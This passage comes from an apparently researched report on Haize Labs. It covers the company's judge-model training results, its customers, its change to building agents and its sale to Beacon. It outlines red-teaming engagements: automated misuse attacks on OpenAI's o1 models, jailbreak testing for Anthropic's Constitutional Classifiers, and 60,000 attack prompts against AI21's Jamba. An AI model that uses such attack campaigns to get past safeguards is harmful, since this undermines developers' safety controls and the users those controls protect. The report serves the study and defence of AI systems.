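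The best published evidence for tournaments comes from other teams' methods. *ArenaRL* (2026) compared several formats with eight answers to each prompt. A full round robin, which compares every pair of answers, takes 28 comparisons and produced a model with an average win rate of 32.9%. A seeded knockout reached 32.5% with far fewer comparisons, needing only seven after the seeding. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which covers long written answers, the best tournament set-up scored 52.28 after one pass through the training data, compared with 46.25 for ordinary pairwise comparison.

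These results make TournO's basic idea plausible, but they don't measure TournO itself, which uses a different mixture of rewards. *Tournament-GRPO* also warns that a rising reward during training doesn't prove that the model is improving, because a tournament reward shows only how an answer did against the others in its group. Developers using any method of this type need a separate test to measure improvement.

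### What others can reproduce

Verdict is the easiest of these works to check. The code and benchmarks are public, and Kalra and Tang describe the pipeline behind each score. A researcher could also run the missing comparison with a majority vote. Exact replication is harder because the pipelines rely on commercial models that their owners update and withdraw. The small j1 judges avoid that problem because the company released the training code and, for j1-micro, the model itself. Sphynx is also on GitHub. For MJ1, Kumar and colleagues named the open model they started from, gave the main training settings and published a demo, so another team would have a good start on rebuilding it.

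*Reasoning Arena* (2026), a paper from researchers at the French AI company Mistral AI, cites TournO. The citation is to a post on Haize Labs' own website, and it does not show that anyone outside the company has replicated the work. The leaderboard's Hugging Face page also gives no independent confirmation of its rankings.

Haize Labs has also reported results from customers' private data. Tang said that Verdict had raised agreement with human judgments by 38% at a company that makes voice agents. His baseline was the customer's operations staff, but a Haize Labs case study uses a single GPT-4o judge. It is unclear from either account whether 38% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If agreement had started at 60%, a relative increase would take it to about 83% and a percentage-point rise to 98%.

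## Customers, change of product and sale

Haize Labs seems never to have published a full customer list. The known names come from its job advertisements, interviews with its staff and press coverage of its sale. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, have confirmed the work in their own documents. Haize Labs named all three in its advertisement for a full-stack engineer. Tang had also named them in September 2024 on *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast, in the episode "Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2", where he said the company had "been selling to" them.

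### OpenAI and Anthropic

In the acknowledgements of its *o1 system card*, the safety report on its first reasoning models, OpenAI thanked Haize Labs and four other red-teaming organisations, Faculty, METR, Apollo Research and Gray Swan AI. OpenAI did not describe there what Haize Labs had found or mention any payment, and it added that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans.

Aidan Ewart of Haize Labs said on The Cognitive Revolution that the team had about a month with the models and ran automated attacks through OpenAI's API. The team concentrated on general misuse, such as fraud, misinformation, sexual content and illegal activity, and left advanced chemistry and biology to specialists. His colleague Brian Huang added that the team also checked results by hand because it did not want to rely only on a model to judge them.

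It is unclear whether Haize Labs tested OpenAI's later models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) includes an answer about the o3 model, evidently from OpenAI, that lists outside testers "such as" METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The list may be incomplete, so the absence of Haize Labs proves little.

The evidence from Anthropic is stronger, because it shows people from the two companies working together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters Anthropic built to block jailbreaks. Three of the co-authors, Tang, Nimit Kalra and Constantin Weisser, worked at Haize Labs, and the paper credits the company with red-teaming prototypes. The lead author, Mrinank Sharma, also praised Haize Labs on its home page. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), has no authors from Haize Labs. The project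 may have ended, or Anthropic may have kept buying testing without listing the testers as authors.

### Customers known only from Haize Labs or the press

The blurb on PamPam, written in Haize Labs' voice, lists Air Canada and Epic Games among its "signed enterprises", along with unnamed Fortune 500 banks and large insurers. After the sale, BetaKit's *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026) reported that Haize Labs had helped Air Canada, Epic Games and the consulting firm Deloitte test and improve their AI.

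BetaKit gave no source for these names. Short news items about acquisitions often draw on the companies' own material, so its list may not be independent of the blurb. None of the three companies appears to have confirmed the work publicly, and the claim about Deloitte comes from BetaKit alone. Haize Labs probably had contracts with Air Canada and Epic Games, since false claims about well-known customers are easily exposed, but nothing is known about the size of the contracts or what Haize Labs tested.

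Haize Labs' home page also carries testimonials from Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, and Joseph Thacker of the security firm AppOmni. Sherrets reported that researchers he had worked with were "blown away" by the product. Thacker recommended it too, but neither wrote that his employer had bought anything from Haize Labs.

Hugging Face, MongoDB and Goodfire were research partners, and Haize Labs' blog has a joint post with each. The Hugging Face post is about the leaderboard, the MongoDB post is the guide to protecting applications that look up documents, and the Goodfire post is about red-teaming a model by changing its internal activations instead of its prompt. A joint post can bring both companies publicity without either paying the other. Hugging Face is a little harder to classify because the 36Kr summary on Simplify describes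 it as a user of Haize Labs' products, and its founders backed Haize Labs.

### What Haize Labs tested for AI21

AI21's work with Haize Labs is the best documented, because AI21 described both the standards and the test. It began with the principles for trustworthy AI of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These are too general to test directly, so AI21 turned them into 60 specific rules, or tenets. It wrote them as short statements of behaviour to avoid because, according to its *AI Code of Conduct*, these had worked best in training. Tenet 5, for example, requires a model to reject requests for content that "discourages freedom, equality and peace".

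Haize Labs then tested Jamba 1.5, AI21's family of open models. Haize Labs' researchers generated 1,000 attack prompts for each of the 60 tenets, or 60,000 in total, according to OECD's *How to train an LLM to follow a code of conduct*, a post written from AI21's point of view. Reading the replies at 30 seconds each would take one person 500 hours, so a test of this size depends on automated scoring.

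With 1,000 prompts per tenet, a tester can see which tenets a model breaks most often. If Jamba broke one tenet on 5% of the prompts, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, so a tenet with a 10% failure rate would be clearly worse. The margin would be wider if many of the prompts were variations on the same attack.

Scoring would have been harder than running the prompts. A judge can decide fairly easily whether an airline's chatbot has offered a discount, but two careful people might disagree about whether an essay defending a wartime blockade "discourages peace". AI21 itself called the tenets "relatively broad concepts".

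The two companies published a joint report in December 2024. In the post announcing it, Haize Labs called its platform "instrumental" in making Jamba meet standards of safety, transparency and reliability. Shanen Boettcher, AI21's chief AI policy officer, wrote in a testimonial on Haize Labs' home page that the findings "improved our systems". Boettcher's statement is better evidence because it comes from the customer and refers to actual changes. But neither statement includes a failure rate from before or after the changes, so we can't tell from them how much Jamba improved.

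The OECD post calls Haize Labs an "independent AI safety organisation", and AI21 Labs cited the engagement as evidence of its accountability. But Tang included AI21 among the companies he was selling to, so Haize Labs had the same conflict of interest as with Anthropic. The test may still have been rigorous, but an outsider would need the prompts, replies and scores to check it.

AI21 later worked with another firm, Enkrypt AI, on a version of the model with further safety training, described in AI21 Labs' *Jamba 1.5a*. Retraining a model is a different job from finding its faults, so the change of partner doesn't mean that AI21 was unhappy with Haize Labs.

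### Free help for small businesses

Haize Labs also ran a free programme that sent its staff to work inside small New York businesses. DevCuration, citing a Fast Company report, called the programme FreeAINYC, and Dina reported that Tang mentioned the pro bono work in a LinkedIn post about the sale. According to BetaKit, Haize Labs helped small businesses use AI, including family restaurants and immigration law firms. None of these accounts gives the number of businesses, the dates or the results.

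The work was very different from testing a frontier model, because a family restaurant has no model of its own to attack. It first needs someone to find a task that AI can do and to connect the software. BetaKit wrote that this experience helped attract Beacon, whose companies also sell to small and traditional organisations.

Before the sale, Tang had also worked with TrueBallot, an election business that Beacon owned. Fast Company, as cited by DevCuration, reported that he helped TrueBallot move to the cloud, bring in new customers and count ballots. It is unclear whether TrueBallot paid for this help, but the project gave Beacon a chance to see his work.

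### From testing models to building agents

Company directory entries such as Crypto News Navigator's *Haize Labs* preserve the company's early description of itself as "the robustness and reliability layer underlying any AI model". By May 2025 Haize Labs had shifted its emphasis from models to the applications that businesses build on them. It promised on its home page to get customers "out of POCs and into production", that is, to turn their proofs of concept (trial projects) into working products. The full-stack advertisement called the product an "AI reliability platform". Haize Labs was still checking other people's work, but this was a broader business, since far more companies build applications than train models.

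By early May 2026, Haize Labs was offering to do the work itself. Its undated job advertisement, *Applied Researcher*, which was online by 9 May, described an "agent foundry" that produced AI agents for many industries. Agents carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and the company said its own matched or outperformed human experts. The new researcher would "turn companies into environments", which means building a simulation of a customer's work where an agent can attempt tasks and be scored. Reinforcement learning would then make the agent's successful behaviour more likely. On its careers page, Haize Labs now called itself "the AI that builds the AI".

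The switch was gradual, and the full-stack job advertisement with the older wording was still online in April 2026. Much of the technology carried over. An environment for training an agent needs varied test cases and a reliable judge, and Haize Labs had already been developing both to find failures. The researcher's duties included evaluation, simulation testing and custom reward models.

A profile of Haize Labs on AI Engineer, checked in August 2026, describes how the company worked with a customer. It first audited the customer's data, then built an agent, compared it with human experts on cases the agent had not seen, and taught the customer's staff to run it. The service still included testing, through what the company called its "Reliability Harness", but Haize Labs was now testing agents it had built, so Tang's original idea of a tester with no conflict of interest no longer described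 this part of the business. The comparison with human experts guards against an inflated result only if someone other than the builder chooses the cases and checks the scores.

The founders do not appear to have explained the change publicly. The *Applied Researcher* advertisement argues that AI is superhuman in mathematics contests but falls short in many real jobs. That is a reason to build better agents, but it doesn't explain why a testing company should build them. The tone of the hiring also changed, from a full-stack advertisement that told applicants the company was "not here to write GPT wrappers or get rich quick" to a later one that asked for people who "love engineering and making money". This might suggest commercial pressure, but the evidence is thin, and the company was still adding staff, with headcount up 20% over a year according to Simplify.

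### The sale to Beacon

Beacon announced on 17 September 2026 that it had bought Haize Labs. Dina reported that the Haize Labs team became Beacon's Applied AI Research Group, with Tang as vice-president of AI research. He would lead the AI operating system, the shared set of tools that Beacon installs across the companies it owns. Steve Li also joined Beacon. The third founder, Richard Liu, may have left before the sale. Dina's article doesn't mention him, and according to DevCuration, the company's team page listed only Tang and Li as co-founders.

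"The Fortune 500 will have no shortage of AI," Tang said in a statement about the deal. He thought making AI useful to the businesses where most people work was harder. He had probably held this view for some months, since the *Applied Researcher* advertisement had sought people who wanted to help more than "Silicon Valley SaaS companies". That view explains why Beacon appealed to him, but not why he sold the company instead of pursuing the same customers independently.

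Beacon owned 45 software companies at the time, up from just over 30 in June. They serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions in fields such as recreation, education, utilities, government and manufacturing. Nilam Ganenthiran, Beacon's founder and chief executive, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by BetaKit that the hard part was making AI "reliable enough that they can depend on it every day".

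The new group has to do this for 45 companies whose products can fail in different ways, from a bad campsite recommendation that annoys a family to a miscounted ballot that can overturn a union election. The group can share the software that generates tests and records results, but staff at each company will have to define what counts as a failure. DevCuration reported that Beacon wants to turn this local knowledge into evaluation systems for each business. Haize Labs had faced the same problem with AI21's 60 tenets, but it had only one family of models to test there.

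The companies did not disclose the price, whether Beacon paid in cash or shares, how long the staff had agreed to stay, or what would happen to Haize Labs' outside customers. Beacon could keep serving those customers, but the team's new role is to support Beacon's own companies. A rival AI developer or a bank might also hesitate to give a holding company's research group access to unreleased systems.

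### General Catalyst's stake in both companies

General Catalyst had invested in both Haize Labs and Beacon before the sale. Tang, a founder of Haize Labs, said on The Cognitive Revolution in September 2024 that the company had "raised a seed round from General Catalyst earlier this summer", but he didn't give the amount or valuation or say who led the round. In June 2026, three months before the sale, General Catalyst and the investment firm HarbourVest led Beacon's $225 million Series C, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Beacon Raises $225 Million Series C to Expand AI-Native Operating System*. Dina's *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up* (2026) named only General Catalyst as the lead.

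No source reports that General Catalyst arranged the sale. As an investor in both companies, it could easily have introduced them, and it would have known more about each than an ordinary buyer or seller. But Beacon was buying about one company a week and already knew Tang through TrueBallot, so it could have found Haize Labs without help.

General Catalyst's stakes in both companies also don't show whether the price was high or low. It would gain from a high price as a shareholder in Haize Labs but bear part of the cost as a shareholder in Beacon. If it owned 10% of each company in ordinary shares, an extra $10 million in cash would bring it $1 million through Haize Labs and cost it $1 million through Beacon. If it owned a larger percentage of Beacon than of Haize Labs, it would benefit from a lower price. Its actual stakes are not public. The other shareholders in Haize Labs, including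 its employees, had more reason to care about the price, and it is not known whether they had independent advice or a competing offer.

If Beacon paid partly in shares, General Catalyst may have exchanged its stake in Haize Labs for one in a larger private company, without receiving any cash yet. The sale alone is therefore not evidence that the seed investment made money.

### Whether AI testing can remain a separate business

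Several larger companies bought AI testing firms around the same time. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, Haize Labs' direct competitor, in 2026. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI, according to DevCuration. Red Hat had bought the London firm Chatterbox Labs in 2025 to add automated safety testing and guardrails to its AI products, according to PrivSource's *AI & Machine Learning Acquisitions in 2025*. These deals suggest that testing is becoming a feature of larger products. Developers have little reason to buy a separate testing tool if the platform they already use includes a good one.

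Still, investors were funding independent firms. In 2026 General Analysis raised a $10 million seed round, and HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI, raised $100 million. In October, Asymptote Labs, a New York startup that records and blocks risky actions by AI coding agents, raised $5.5 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do*). But these rounds reflect what investors expect, and some may be hoping for a sale like Promptfoo's.

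A paying customer is better evidence that testing can be a business on its own. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the Beam model hired Gray Swan to test it before release. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each scenario, and either an LLM judge or a fixed check of the system's state determined whether each attempt had succeeded. Haize Labs, which OpenAI had thanked alongside Gray Swan in 2024, had started with a similar service.

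Independent testers and platforms that include testing can probably both survive, because they sell different things. A team building an application wants convenient tests that run every time it changes the code, and a larger platform can include those. A developer that wants outsiders to trust a safety claim needs a tester it doesn't own. The market for outside testing may be small, since few companies train leading models, and those that do can build much of the software themselves. Haize Labs had served both markets, but it was already moving into building agents before Beacon bought it. Its sale is therefore weaker evidence about the future of independent testing than OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo.
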